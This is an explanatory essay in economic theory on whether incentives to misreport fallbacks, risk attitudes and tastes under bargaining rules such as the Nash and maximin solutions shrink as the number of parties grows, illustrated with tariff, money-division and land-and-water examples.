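# Incentives to misreport utilities in bargaining as the number of parties grows

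## Bargaining rules, misreports and what it means for an incentive to vanish

A bargaining rule is a procedure that takes the preferences several parties report and returns a single agreement. An arbitrator might use one to settle a tariff dispute, or a city to divide its budget among projects. The modern theory dates from 1950, when the mathematician John Nash described bargaining as a choice among lists of utilities, numbers that measure how much each party values an outcome. Whoever applies the rule sees only the reports, so a party can often get a better agreement by reporting falsely, for example by exaggerating its losses or the value of its alternatives. Economists have asked since at least the 1970s whether this incentive fades as the number of parties grows. The answer depends on the rule, on what the parties are dividing and on which quantity one hopes will fade.

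### The bargaining problem and four rules

Nash's model starts with a set S of feasible utilities. For every possible agreement, S contains a list (x₁, …, xₙ) of what that agreement is worth to each of the n parties. The model also has a disagreement point d = (d₁, …, dₙ), which lists the utilities the parties would have if the talks failed. Party i's disagreement utility, or fallback, is dᵢ, and its surplus from an agreement is xᵢ − dᵢ.

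*Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) sets out the usual assumptions. S is closed, bounded and convex, and at least one agreement is better than the fallback for every party. Convexity means that the parties can agree to toss a coin between two agreements, and each values the toss at the average of its utilities for the two. A party's utilities therefore reflect its attitude to risk as well as its ranking of the agreements, so it can misreport its attitude to risk even when it reports its ranking truthfully.

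Four rules recur in the literature:

- The Nash rule maximizes the product of the surpluses, (x₁ − d₁) × … × (xₙ − dₙ).
- The maximin rule, which economists also call egalitarian, maximizes the smallest surplus, minᵢ (xᵢ − dᵢ).
- The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule maximizes minᵢ (xᵢ − dᵢ)/(aᵢ − dᵢ), where aᵢ is the most that party i could get from any agreement that leaves nobody below its fallback.
- The utilitarian rule maximizes the sum x₁ + … + xₙ.

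The Nash, maximin and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules consider only agreements that leave every party at or above its fallback. The basic utilitarian rule has no such restriction. Kalai–Smorodinsky amounts to applying maximin after dividing each party's surplus by the largest surplus that party could get.

In an example from Kıbrıs's survey, the European Union and a country applying to join it negotiate over the tariff t, between 0 and 1, that the candidate will charge on imports from the Union. If they fail to agree, both get 0. The Union's utility is 1 − t and the candidate's is √t. The square root makes the candidate risk-averse, because each increase in the tariff is worth less to it than the previous increase of the same size.

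Under the Nash rule, the product (1 − t)√t peaks at t = 1/3. Maximin raises the smaller surplus until the two are equal, at 1 − t = √t, or about t = 0.38. Kalai–Smorodinsky also gives about 0.38, because each side can gain at most 1 and the conversion therefore changes nothing. The utilitarian sum 1 − t + √t peaks at t = 1/4, where the candidate's gain from a slightly higher tariff equals the Union's loss. The same honest reports lead to three different tariffs, and the candidate, which wants a high one, does worst under the utilitarian rule.

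### Lies about fallback, scale and shape

A fallback misreport is a false statement of dᵢ, typically a claim that the party would do well without a deal. A scale misreport multiplies all of a party's gains and losses by the same number. A shape misreport changes how utility varies across outcomes, as when a risk-averse party poses as risk-neutral. The table shows the tariff each rule selects when one side in the example lies and the other is honest.

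| Rule | Both honest | Union doubles its scale | Union claims a fallback of 0.2 | Candidate reports t instead of √t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Maximin | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Utilitarian | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.25 | every tariff ties |

The Nash tariff does not respond to scale because doubling one party's surplus doubles the whole product at every tariff, so the peak stays where it was. Nash made this a requirement of his theory because he reasoned that two utility functions that differ only in scale describe the same preferences, so the choice between them should not affect the agreement. The utilitarian tariff does not respond to the fallback because subtracting d₁ + … + dₙ from the sum lowers it by the same amount at every tariff. Maximin compares one party's surplus directly with another's, so lying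 about either scale or the fallback moves its tariff.

Whether a party gains by overstating or understating its scale depends on the rule. Under maximin, doubling its reported scale makes the Union look well off and raises the tariff to 0.61, which is bad for the Union. Claiming half its true scale would instead lower the tariff to 0.17. Under the utilitarian rule, the Union gains by overstating its scale, because larger reported stakes carry more weight in the sum. Neither formula limits how far the Union can lower the tariff by lying. The tariff goes to zero as the Union's claimed scale goes to zero under maximin, or to infinity under the utilitarian rule.

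A designer can prevent scale lies by normalizing the reports. *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) derives one such rule from axioms. The rule rescales every party's utility to run from 0 to 1 and then adds the results. Parties can still lie about shape, and Sobel's *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism* analyses the game in which n parties submit false utility functions to this rule. The utilitarian rule's immunity to fallback lies is also more fragile than the table suggests. Kıbrıs points out that the basic rule can leave a party worse off than no deal would, and that restricting the choice to agreements everyone prefers to disagreement prevents this. With that restriction, a Union that claims a fallback of 0.8 rules out every tariff above 0.2, which lowers the outcome from 0.25 to 0.2.

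Rescaling a party's reported utility doesn't change the Nash rule's outcome, but shape lies can. The Nash product peaks where a small rise in the tariff increases the candidate's surplus by the same percentage as it cuts the Union's. For a party with utility √t, a given rise in the tariff yields half the percentage increase that it yields for a party with utility t, so the product peaks at a lower tariff. Risk aversion is therefore a disadvantage under the Nash rule, and a risk-averse party benefits from hiding it.

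Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian proved in 1979 that when two parties divide a single good under the Nash rule, and may report only risk-averse or risk-neutral utilities, each does best to claim risk neutrality whatever the other claims, so they split the good equally. This result depends a good deal on the restriction on reports. *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility* (Gómez, 2003) drops the restriction and lets the parties claim to enjoy risk. No single lie is then best whatever the other party claims, and many outcomes can be stable. In a two-party example, the more risk-averse party would get a third of the goods if both were honest, and half if both could make only risk-averse or risk-neutral claims. Without the restriction, it may end up with anything between a quarter and a half.

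All this assumes that everybody knows the order of each party's preferences, for example that the candidate wants a high tariff. When the parties bargain over several goods, a party can also lie about which ones it prefers. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, studied this larger set of lies for two parties, and Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, extended the analysis to any number of parties.

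### Why reported utilities invite lies

Let f be the rule, uᵢ party i's true utility and vᵢ the utility it reports. The party chooses vᵢ to maximize uᵢ(f(v₁, …, vₙ)). If the outcome depends on the reports, there is no general reason why the honest report vᵢ = uᵢ should be the best choice. A rule is strategy-proof if no party can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others report.

Strategy-proof rules exist, but some are useless, such as one that ignores the reports or one that lets a single party dictate the outcome. Strategy-proofness can also conflict with other properties a designer wants. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) recounts the founding result, which Leonid Hurwicz proved in 1972. In a standard exchange economy, where parties trade goods they already own, no strategy-proof rule can both leave every party at least as well off as without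 trade and always reach an efficient outcome, one where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses.

Using an auction or several rounds of offers instead of asking for utilities outright does not avoid the problem. By what economists call the revelation principle, any equilibrium outcome of such a procedure is also the outcome of a rule that asks for preferences directly and makes honesty an equilibrium. To construct this rule, the designer works out which message each kind of party would have sent in the original procedure, and has the rule choose the outcome those messages would have produced. Since no party could gain by sending a different message in the original procedure, none can gain by misreporting its preferences under the new rule. Studying direct reports therefore covers the other procedures too.

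Increasing the number of parties also doesn't make exactly strategy-proof rules efficient. Jackson and Barbera (1995) characterized the strategy-proof rules for exchange economies and found that they all let parties trade only in a limited number of proportions fixed in advance. The number of proportions can rise with the number of parties, but the outcomes stay inefficient even in the limit. Large numbers can therefore help only with rules that are open to manipulation, by making manipulation not worth the trouble.

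### Measuring how far a rule falls short

Azevedo and Budish (2017) observe in *Strategy-proofness in the Large* that a mechanism fails to be strategy-proof if even one participant can gain slightly by misreporting under one configuration of preferences. They also explain that designers value strategy-proofness because participants need not guess what others will do, and those who lack the skill to manipulate the mechanism do not lose out to those who have it. An approximate version keeps much of this benefit. It requires that no party can gain more than some small amount ε by misreporting, where ε may shrink as the number of parties n grows.

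A second measure works by ratio. Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026), in *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division*, define the incentive ratio of a rule as the largest factor by which a party can multiply its true utility through a lie:

incentive ratio = sup uᵢ(outcome when i lies) / uᵢ(outcome when i is honest),

where the supremum runs over all parties, all lies and all sets of reports by the others. A ratio of 1 means the rule is strategy-proof. In the tariff example the candidate's lie about its shape raises the Nash tariff from 1/3 to 1/2 and its true utility from 0.58 to 0.71, a factor of 1.22. That is a single case, so it shows only that the Nash rule's ratio is at least 1.22 in problems of this type.

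The ratio depends on where zero utility is set. Adding 1 to the candidate's utility everywhere doesn't change its preferences, but the same lie then yields a factor of 1.08. *Aziz and colleagues* avoid this ambiguity by measuring utility as the share of a budget that goes to projects a voter approves of, which has a natural zero. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) studies rules that merge many rankings into one. There, the ratio is infinite exactly when a voter with utility 0 can gain anything, so an infinite ratio may reflect a tiny gain. Otherwise the ratio is at most the number of pairs of alternatives, because the smallest positive utility is 1 and the largest is the number of pairs.

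Both measures so far are worst cases, which can be very different from typical ones. In an auction of many identical units where all winners pay the same market-clearing price, Azevedo and Budish note that, however many bidders there are, someone can construct a set of bids at which one bidder moves the price a lot by asking for slightly less. The worst-case gain therefore never disappears. But a bidder who does not know the others' bids, and thinks of them as random draws from a large population, has almost no chance of facing such a set, so its expected gain does vanish as the number of bidders grows. Azevedo and Budish propose judging rules by this kind of expected gain, a criterion they call strategy-proofness in the large. For one budget rule, Aziz and colleagues proved that the worst-case ratio grows in proportion to the number of voters, but the average ratio they measured in simulations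 was much lower.

Whether the worst-case or the average gain from misreporting matters more depends on what the parties know. A lobbyist who has seen everyone else's submission can look for a point where a small misreport changes the outcome. The average is the better guide for someone filling in a form among thousands of strangers, because they don't have the information to find such a point.

### Private outcomes, shared outcomes and what can shrink

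An outcome is private when each party receives its own bundle, as when heirs divide an estate, and shared when the same decision applies to all parties. The tariff is a shared outcome, but with only two parties who want opposite things, bargaining over it is mathematically the same as dividing a cake. The two problems differ once a third party joins, because the cake can be cut into three slices while all three parties still face the same tariff.

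Economists in the 1970s already suspected that increasing the number of people affects manipulation in opposite ways for private and public goods. For private goods, Postlewaite and Roberts (1976), in *The Incentives for Price-Taking Behavior in Large Exchange Economies*, showed that the gain one consumer can get by manipulating prices goes to zero as the economy grows, at least when it grows by adding copies of the same consumers. Green, Kohlberg and Laffont (1976), in *Partial Equilibrium Approach to the Free-Rider Problem*, cited this result and added that with public goods, which everyone shares, manipulation becomes more acute as numbers rise.

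Claims like these are easy to misread because "the incentive vanishes" can refer to a party's influence on the outcome, its gain from lying, the size of its lie, or the combined effect of everyone's lies. As the number of parties grows, some of these can shrink while others do not. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences mentions the example of farmers who share the cost of a drainage system. In a version with invented numbers, the system is worth 100 to each of n farmers and costs 60 per farmer. The village builds it if the reported values cover the total cost, and bills each farmer in proportion to the value he or she reported. If all the farmers are honest, each pays 60 and gains 40.

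With two farmers, one can cut their report from 100 to 20 without stopping the project. Their bill drops to 20, a saving of 40. With three or more, the others' honest reports already cover the whole cost, so a farmer can report 0 and save the full 60. The gain from lying rises because the farmer no longer affects whether the village builds. The lie also grows, from 80 to 100, and neither the gain nor the lie shrinks at any larger n. If every farmer reasons this way, the village builds nothing and each of them loses the 40 that honesty would have brought.

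A market for private goods can behave quite differently. Rustichini (1990), in *Convergence to Price-Taking Behavior in a Simple Market*, considered m buyers and m sellers (n = 2m parties) and a price that equates the demand and supply they report. Every trader shades its report to move the price in its favor. In equilibrium, misreports shrink at least as fast as 1/m and their influence at least as fast as 1/m². With ten times as many traders, each misreport is roughly a tenth as large and has a hundredth of the effect. The combined harm also disappears, because the market quickly approaches the efficient outcome that honest reports would give.

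A vanishing gain does not by itself guarantee small lies, as a model in Green, Kohlberg and Laffont's paper shows. Each party states what a public project is worth to it, as a positive or negative sum, and the project goes ahead if the total is not negative. A party whose report reverses the decision pays a tax equal to the loss it causes the others. This rule is strategy-proof, but the taxes leave a surplus. When the true values scatter around zero, the expected surplus grows like √n, so the surplus per party falls like 1/√n. If the organizers return the surplus in equal shares, a party's report affects its own rebate, and honesty is no longer always best.

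In a large group, the rebate a party can hope to influence is tiny, and so is the penalty for lying, because one report among thousands seldom reverses the decision. Green and colleagues stress that both shrink at the same rate, 1/√n, so the size of the best lie depends on a finer comparison between them. They assumed that each party regards the others' values as independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero, and found that the best report converges to the truth as the group grows. The probability that the group makes the right decision then approaches one. If the comparison had gone the other way, large lies could have persisted in large groups and together reversed the decision, even though each liar gained almost nothing.

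## Dividing a fixed sum when each party states its own fallback

Suppose that several parties must agree on how to split a sum of money, and that each has a fallback, such as a competing offer. Everybody knows that each party's utility is the money it receives, so a party can misreport only its fallback, not the scale or shape of its utility function. Let S now stand for the sum of money, and let D = d₁ + … + dₙ be the total of the n fallbacks, which is less than S.

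### Three rules, one division

Once every party has received its fallback, S − D remains. The Nash, maximin and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules all split this remainder equally, so party i receives

xᵢ = dᵢ + (S − D)/n.

Under the Nash rule, if two parties have unequal surpluses a and b, giving each of them the average leaves the total unchanged and raises the product of the two by ((a − b)/2)². The product of all the surpluses is therefore largest only when they are equal. Under maximin, the smallest surplus can't exceed the average, (S − D)/n, and reaches it only if all surpluses are equal. Kalai–Smorodinsky gives the same answer as maximin because it divides every party's surplus by the same number, S − D, which is the surplus any party could in principle get if the others stayed at their fallbacks.

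The utilitarian rule doesn't select a division, since every division of the full sum has the same total. But when utilities are unknown, it can be hard to tell this rule from the others. In *On the consistency of data with bargaining theories*, Chambers and Echenique (2014) asked what an outsider could infer from a record of settlements alone. If the fallbacks are equal and never change, the Nash, maximin and utilitarian rules are compatible with exactly the same records, those in which all the parties' shares rise and fall together.

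### What one false claim earns

If party i overstates its fallback by e, the rule credits it with e more before splitting the remainder. The remainder shrinks by e, and the party's own share of it by e/n. The net gain is

e − e/n = e(1 − 1/n).

A party that overstates its fallback by e reduces the surplus left to divide by e. It bears only 1/n of that reduction and the other parties bear the rest, so its gain rises with n, from half of e with two parties towards e as n grows.

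Suppose S = 100n and every party's true fallback is 60. If all parties report honestly, each gets 100 for any n. The table shows the outcome when one party claims 80 and the others report honestly.

| Parties | The liar receives | Each other party receives | The others' combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 110 | 90 | 10 |
| 10 | 118 | 98 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 119.98 | 99.98 | 19.98 |

The victims' combined loss grows with n, but each victim loses only 20/n and so has less reason to check the claim. Suppose exposing the lie would cost 5. With two parties, the single victim would recover 10 and will pay for the check. With ten, each victim would recover only 2, so none will pay alone, even though together they would recover 18.

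Each party's outcome is private, but the gain from misreporting does not vanish as the number of parties grows, because the division rule adds each party's stated fallback directly to its own share. The gain does vanish in the large exchange economies that Postlewaite and Roberts studied, where a trader gains only by moving a common price.

A party that knows the others' claims can claim much more than 80. It can claim everything above their fallbacks, which is 140 with two parties, 460 with ten and 40,060 with a thousand, and receive that amount. A party with a fallback of 0 would receive 1/n of the remainder by reporting honestly and can get arbitrarily close to all of it by lying, so the incentive ratio is n as long as no fallback is negative. Nobody would believe a claim of 40,060 when all the others report 60, so in practice the size of the lie depends on what the arbitrator will believe.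 For any believable exaggeration e, the gain is close to e once there are more than a handful of parties.

### When everyone overclaims

Write cᵢ for the fallback that party i claims. The formula then becomes

xᵢ = S/n + (cᵢ − average claim),

so a party gains only by claiming more than the average. If everyone in the example claims 80, everyone still gets 100. The lies cancel, but this doesn't make honesty safe. One party that reports 60 while all the others report 80 gets 90 when n is 2, 82 when n is 10 and 80.02 when n is 1,000.

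If the average claim exceeds 100, no division can meet every claim. If the talks then fail, each party gets only its true fallback of 60 and loses 40.

While the claims add up to less than S, each party would still gain by claiming a little more. The process can stop when they add up to exactly S, and every party then receives what it claims. A party that raised its claim would end the agreement and fall back to dᵢ, and one that lowered its claim by δ would lose δ(1 − 1/n). Any set of claims that adds up to S is therefore an equilibrium, provided no party claims less than its true fallback. In one such equilibrium all parties claim 100, which reproduces the honest outcome. In another, with ten parties, one claims 460 and nine claim 60. The rule does not favour the first over the second, so the final division need not reflect the true fallbacks, except that no party receives less than its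 own.

There are also equilibria in which the talks fail, and the excess claims needed to sustain them shrink as the number of parties grows. If two parties both claim 120, either could rescue the deal by dropping to 80, which is still better than the 60 it gets if the talks fail. A rescue stops being worthwhile only when both claim more than 140. With n parties, the threshold is 100 + 40/(n − 1), or about 104.4 with ten parties and 100.04 with a thousand. In a large group, claims only slightly above the feasible level can therefore leave everybody at 60, with no single party able to gain by lowering its claim.

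The position resembles a game that *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) uses to connect Nash's rule to the behaviour of self-interested players. Two players each name an amount simultaneously. If the amounts are compatible, both get what they named. Otherwise they get their fallbacks. The main difference is that the reporting rule divides any leftover money, while Nash's game does not. In both games, any demands that exactly use up the sum and leave nobody below their fallback form an equilibrium.

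Nash narrowed down the equilibria by adding uncertainty, so that incompatible demands might still go through. Kıbrıs reports that the equilibrium converges to the Nash rule's outcome as that chance goes to zero. Suppose the players are dividing money and the chance of a deal falls smoothly as total demand rises. Asking for one more unit adds the same risk whoever asks, but the player with the larger surplus loses more if the deal fails, so that player has more reason to hold back. The demands settle only when the surpluses are equal.

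The argument extends to n parties, and adding the same uncertainty to the reporting rule would also equalize the parties' surpluses over their true fallbacks, which are what they risk being left with. Strategic claims could thus produce the same division as honest ones, but only if the parties know enough about one another to find the equilibrium, which is unlikely among a thousand strangers with private fallbacks.

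### Rules designed to respond to fallbacks

In *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point* (1987), William Thomson studied how a party's utility changes when only its fallback rises. The Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and maximin rules never make that party worse off. Bargaining theorists have mostly treated this property as a virtue, which seems reasonable when the fallbacks are known. But when each party reports its own fallback, the property means that a party never loses by overstating it, provided that an agreement remains possible.

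Thomson's second requirement was that nobody else should gain when one party's fallback rises. With two parties this adds nothing. *Disagreement point monotonicity, transfer responsiveness, and the egalitarian bargaining solution* (Bossert, 1994) explains that with three or more, maximin still meets this requirement, but the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules can fail it. Suppose that two of three parties co-own a firm and the third is its rival. A settlement that gives the firm a fraction t of some contract is worth t to each owner and 1 − t to the rival. If all fallbacks are 0, the Nash product t²(1 − t) peaks at about t = 0.67. If one owner claims a fallback of 0.3, the product (t − 0.3)t(1 − t) peaks at about 0.73, so the other owner also gains and has no reason to expose the lie. This can't happen when the parties divide a simple sum of money, because every other party loses e/n.

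Bossert showed that equal losses of this kind nearly single out maximin. With at least three parties, maximin is the only continuous rule that leaves nobody below their fallback, leaves no gain available to everyone at once, and satisfies a condition on shifts in bargaining power. When one party's fallback rises and another's falls, the first must not lose, the second must not gain, and no bystander may gain more than the first or lose more than the second. A successor, *Disagreement point axioms and the egalitarian bargaining solution* (2011), required each party's payoff to fall strictly whenever anyone else's fallback rises. Together with other axioms, this characterizes the weighted versions of maximin, in which the surpluses keep fixed proportions instead of being equal. Under all of these rules, a party that overstates its fallback lowers everyone else's payoff.

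In real disputes, people often state both a fallback and a claim, such as a promised pension that the fund can no longer pay. Chun and Thomson's *Bargaining problems with claims* (1992) added claims to Nash's model as a separate list of utilities that the parties cannot all have at once. Karos warns against confusing claims with fallbacks, because a party may well accept less than its claim but won't knowingly accept less than its fallback.

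When parties state claims as well as fallbacks, they have a second number to exaggerate. Chun and Thomson's proportional solution gives every party the same fraction of the gap between its fallback and its claim. In the earlier example, S = 100n and every fallback is 60. If every party's genuine claim is 140, the solution covers half of each gap of 80, so everyone gets 100. If one party doubles its gap by claiming 220, it gets about 113 when n is 2, 133 when n is 10 and 139.92 when n is 1,000. The gain again rises with the number of parties, because the inflated claim lowers the common fraction by less.

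The main alternative, which *Efficient solutions for bargaining problems with claims* (1994) calls the extended claim-egalitarian solution, equalizes how far each party falls short of its claim. When every claim can be cut by the same amount without pushing anyone below a fallback, a party that overstates its claim by e gains e(1 − 1/n), the same as it would gain by overstating its fallback by e under the Nash rule.

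### How people bargain with unequal fallbacks

With n = 2, the formula implies that an extra unit of fallback adds half a unit to a party's settlement, but laboratory subjects respond less than this. In *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) had subjects earn their fallbacks instead of assigning them. About a quarter of the time, one side's fallback was worth more than half the sum, so an equal split would have left that side worse off than no deal. Subjects still responded less to their bargaining position than theory predicts. If an arbitrator also leans towards equal splits, a party that overstates its fallback by e will gain less than e(1 − 1/n), but it will gain the full amount if the arbitrator applies the formula mechanically.

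Entitlements seem to affect bargaining even when the available money can no longer cover them. Gächter and Riedl (2003) tested this experimentally in *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining with Infeasible Claims* and found strong effects on bargaining behaviour.

With three parties, the effect of a high fallback depends on the voting rule. Luis Miller, Maria Montero and Christoph Vanberg ran an experiment in which subjects divided points and received their fallbacks if talks broke down. According to the University of Nottingham's summary of the 2018 paper, subjects with higher fallbacks demanded more and received better offers when everyone had to agree. Under majority rule, the others were more likely to leave them out of the deal, and they sometimes earned significantly less. The fallbacks were real, so the result is only indirect evidence about lying. It suggests that overstating a fallback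 helps a party because that party can veto the deal, whereas under majority rule the others can reach a deal with someone who demands less.

A three-person design in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists announce experiments in advance, comes closer to the problem of false fallbacks. One person proposes how to divide 100 points, worth 20 euros, with two responders whose fallbacks are 10 or 45 points with equal probability. Subjects play 20 games, each in a new group, and fallbacks are public in ten games and private in the other ten. If the first proposal fails, bargaining ends with probability 1/6 or 5/6, depending on the treatment. If a second proposal fails, bargaining always ends.

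In this design, a responder exaggerates by refusing an offer. When the talks will probably continue and everyone must agree, the theory predicts that a responder with a fallback of 10 will turn down 33 points in a nearly equal split. Under majority rule, it predicts that the same responder will accept. In a model of this type, Piazolo and Vanberg (2025), in *Legislative bargaining with private information*, explain that proposers must offer responders more under unanimity because responders benefit from appearing to have high fallbacks. Both the model and the design have three parties, so neither tests whether exaggeration increases as more join.

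### Verifying the fallbacks

An arbitrator could demand evidence of each party's fallback. Many fallbacks in private disputes can be documented, since a competing offer comes with a letter and a house has a market price. Having the arbitrator check the claims also avoids the problem that no single party harmed by an exaggerated fallback wants to pay for checking it.

Random audits may be enough to deter false claims. Suppose the arbitrator audits a random fraction of the claims, resets any false one to the truth and fines the liar 100. To deter the overclaim of 20 in the example, the arbitrator must audit about 9 percent of claims with two parties, 15 percent with ten and 17 percent with a thousand. The required rate rises with n but levels off, because the gain from this overclaim can never exceed 20. A large number of parties is therefore no great obstacle where evidence exists and fines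 are enforceable.

However, knowing how much money each party would get without a deal doesn't always settle what its fallback is worth to it. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (van Damme and Lang, 2022) gives an example in which two people must decide who gets an indivisible dollar, perhaps by lottery, and both know that each gets 25 cents if they fail to agree. A risk-averse person values a sure 25 cents more highly, relative to a gamble on the dollar, than a risk-neutral person does, but bank statements don't show how risk-averse someone is. With full information, standard bargaining rules would give the more risk-averse person a better chance of winning the dollar.

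Van Damme and Lang prove that an efficient rule often can't respond to parties' unverifiable claims about their fallbacks. Suppose all parties know some agreement beats disagreement, and their private fallbacks are statistically independent. An efficient rule then always reaches an agreement, so no party ever receives its fallback. A party therefore ranks the possible reports in the same way whether its fallback is high or low, and if one report led to a better expected outcome, it would submit that report in either case. Honest reporting is possible only if a party's expected utility from the agreement doesn't depend on its fallback. This holds for any number of parties.

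An equal split meets the condition and removes the incentive to lie. In the example, it also gives everyone 100, the same share they would get from the formula if all reported honestly. But an equal split can fail when fallbacks differ. A party with a true fallback of 110 would refuse a share of 100, and raising that share would give everyone else a reason to claim 110 too.

When fallbacks are correlated, one party's report contains information about another's. Van Damme and Lang show that this doesn't make honesty easier to sustain when two parties split a sum, provided that every combination of fallbacks is possible. Their proof relies on one party's loss being the other's gain, so it doesn't apply to three parties. For that case, they construct an example in which an efficient rule does respond to fallbacks. Additional parties can therefore make honesty easier to sustain in this respect,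 although the designer must know how the fallbacks are related.

The other option is to give up some efficiency and let the talks fail occasionally after a high claim. A party whose fallback really is high loses less when talks fail, so the risk discourages others from overstating theirs. In the running example, a claim of 80 would have to end the talks with probability 20 percent at n = 2, 31 percent at n = 10 and 33 percent at n = 1,000. If ten parties out of a thousand truly have fallbacks of 80, and each claim can end the talks independently, the parties reach agreement less than 2 percent of the time. Van Damme and Lang object to inefficient rules even in small groups, because parties who see a profitable deal collapse will want to renegotiate it.

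Even with perfect verification, parties can still improve their true fallbacks, as negotiation manuals advise. Suppose a party can spend 15 to raise its true fallback from 60 to 80, for instance by securing another offer that it doesn't intend to accept. This raises its share by only 10 when there are two parties, so neither invests, but by more than 15 when there are more than four, whatever the others do. In the larger group, everyone therefore invests, and each party still receives 100 but keeps only 85 after paying for the investment.

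## Dividing goods when each party reports its own utility function

Even if an arbitrator has verified every party's fallback, so that no party can gain by inflating its own, the arbitrator must still rely on the parties to report how much they value the goods being divided. Each party reports a whole utility function and can misreport its shape. A party gains more by misreporting its attitude to risk when there are a thousand parties than when there are two, but the gain from misreporting tastes usually shrinks to almost nothing as the group grows.

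### One good and a false attitude to risk

Suppose n parties divide n units of a single good, such as hectares of identical land, so that an equal division gives each party one unit. If they fail to agree, they get nothing. A party's utility from x units is x^a, where a is above 0 and at most 1. With a = 1, the party is risk-neutral and values a coin toss between one unit and nothing at half a unit. With a = 0.5, it values the same toss at a quarter of a unit.

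A little extra land for party i raises the Nash product by the proportion aᵢ/xᵢ per unit, so the product peaks when this ratio is the same for everybody. Each party therefore receives land in proportion to the a it reports:

xᵢ = n·aᵢ/(a₁ + … + aₙ).

If every party's true value is 0.5 and all report it honestly, each gets one unit. A party that reports 1 while the others report honestly gets 2n/(n + 1) units.

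| Parties | Units for a lone liar | Liar's true utility (1 if honest) | Units for a lone honest party when all others report 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.15 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 1.35 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 1.41 | 0.50 |

As in the tariff example, posing as less risk-averse benefits a party because the rule compares percentage gains. Face-to-face bargaining is similar, since a party that fears a breakdown will settle for less. In the 2002 paper on misreported utilities, Kıbrıs cites a 1981 proof that a party does better when its opponent is replaced by a more risk-averse one with the same preferences, and a later extension of this result to any number of parties.

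The gain grows with n for the same reason as with false fallbacks. A liar that doubles its reported a doubles the numerator of its share. The denominator also rises, which limits the gain, but it rises very little in a large group.

A party doesn't need to know anything about the others to tell this lie. Its share rises with its own a whatever they report, so a = 1 is always the best claim. Crawford and Varian showed this for two parties and one good in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (1979). According to Gómez, Yakar Kannai showed the corresponding result for several goods in 1977, assuming that everyone knows how each party ranks the possible bundles. The best report is then the least concave utility function that fits the party's ranking, which is the one with the least risk aversion that the rule accepts.

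With one good, the least concave function is a straight line, and if everyone reports a straight line, everyone gets one unit. Honest reports would lead to the same division if the parties were all equally risk-averse, but not if they differed. For example, two parties at 0.25 and 0.75 would get 0.5 and 1.5 units if both were honest, but they get one each if both are strategic. Many people would call the equal division fairer. Lying mainly hurts a party that stays honest while everyone else lies, and the last column of the table shows that this party does worse as the group grows.

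In Gómez's two-party model, where parties may also claim to enjoy risk, a party that can commit to its claim first has an advantage because it can pick the stable outcome it likes best.

### Two goods and false tastes

Now let there be n units each of two goods, say land and water. A party's utility from x units of land and y units of water is x^a·y^(1−a), so a measures how much it cares about land relative to water. The Nash rule gives party i

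xᵢ = n·aᵢ/(a₁ + … + aₙ) and yᵢ = n·(1 − aᵢ)/((1 − a₁) + … + (1 − aₙ)).

The formula for land is the same as before. Suppose one party prefers land, with a true value of 0.8, and all the others are at 0.5 and report honestly. The table shows the first party's best report.

| Parties | Best report | Land and water if honest | Land and water with the best lie | Gain in true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
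| 2 | 0.72 | 1.23 and 0.57 | 1.18 and 0.72 | 1.2% |
| 10 | 0.78 | 1.51 and 0.43 | 1.48 and 0.46 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.7998 | 1.60 and 0.40 | 1.60 and 0.40 | 0.00001% |

A party now lies by understating its enthusiasm. To see why, suppose the arbitrator gives every party one token and sets prices at which the tokens buy exactly all the land and water. A party at a spends the fraction a of its token on land. The price of land is then the average a in the group, the price of water is 1 minus that average, and each party gets the bundle in the formulas above. The Nash rule therefore gives the same result as a market with equal incomes.

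With two parties, the lie lowers the price of land from 0.65 to 0.61, which helps the party that wants land most, but it also makes that party spend more of its token on water than it would like. With a thousand parties, even a report of 0.5 would lower the price of land only from 0.5003 to 0.5. The party would end up with one unit of each good and 17 percent less utility than if it had reported honestly. A lie of size δ reduces the party's utility by roughly δ² because it misdirects spending, and increases it by roughly δ/n through lower prices. The size of the best lie therefore shrinks like 1/n, and the gain from it like 1/n².

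The first example also corresponds to a market, but each party's income is proportional to the value of a that it reports, so a false report changes how much the party can spend. In the second example, the two exponents must add up to 1, which fixes every party's income at one token. A false report therefore changes only prices and what the party buys.

Without this restriction on the exponents, the parties could report x^(ba)·y^(b(1−a)), with b anywhere up to 1. Then b would describe their attitude to risk and would again act as income. Kannai's result implies that each party would do best to claim b = 1. If they all did, their incomes would be equal and they would lie only slightly, about taste. But a party that honestly reports b = 0.5 while the others claim 1 has about half their income, however large the group. So the incentive to lie in the two-good case fades as the group grows only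 if the designer fixes the scale for risk in advance or every party knows to claim b = 1.

The Nash rule matches an equal-income market for any utility functions under which doubling a party's bundle doubles its utility. For linear utilities, where each unit of a good is always worth the same to a party, Bei, Tao and colleagues (2023) use a condition in *The Incentive Guarantees Behind Nash Welfare in Divisible Resources Allocation* that shows why. The rule gives each good only to parties whose total utility rises by the largest proportion per unit of that good. If that proportion is the good's price, each party's spending equals its total utility divided by itself, so every party spends 1.

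### When one report stops moving prices

The gain from manipulating prices goes to zero when an economy grows by replication, which means adding copies of the same parties. Postlewaite and Roberts showed that it also goes to zero when the growing economies approach a limit at which equilibrium prices change continuously with small changes in the population. *Strong Monotonicity and Perturbation-Proofness of Exchange Economies* (Watt, 2022) reports that Matthew Jackson showed in 1992 that, under this continuity condition, a party's best report also converges to the truth.

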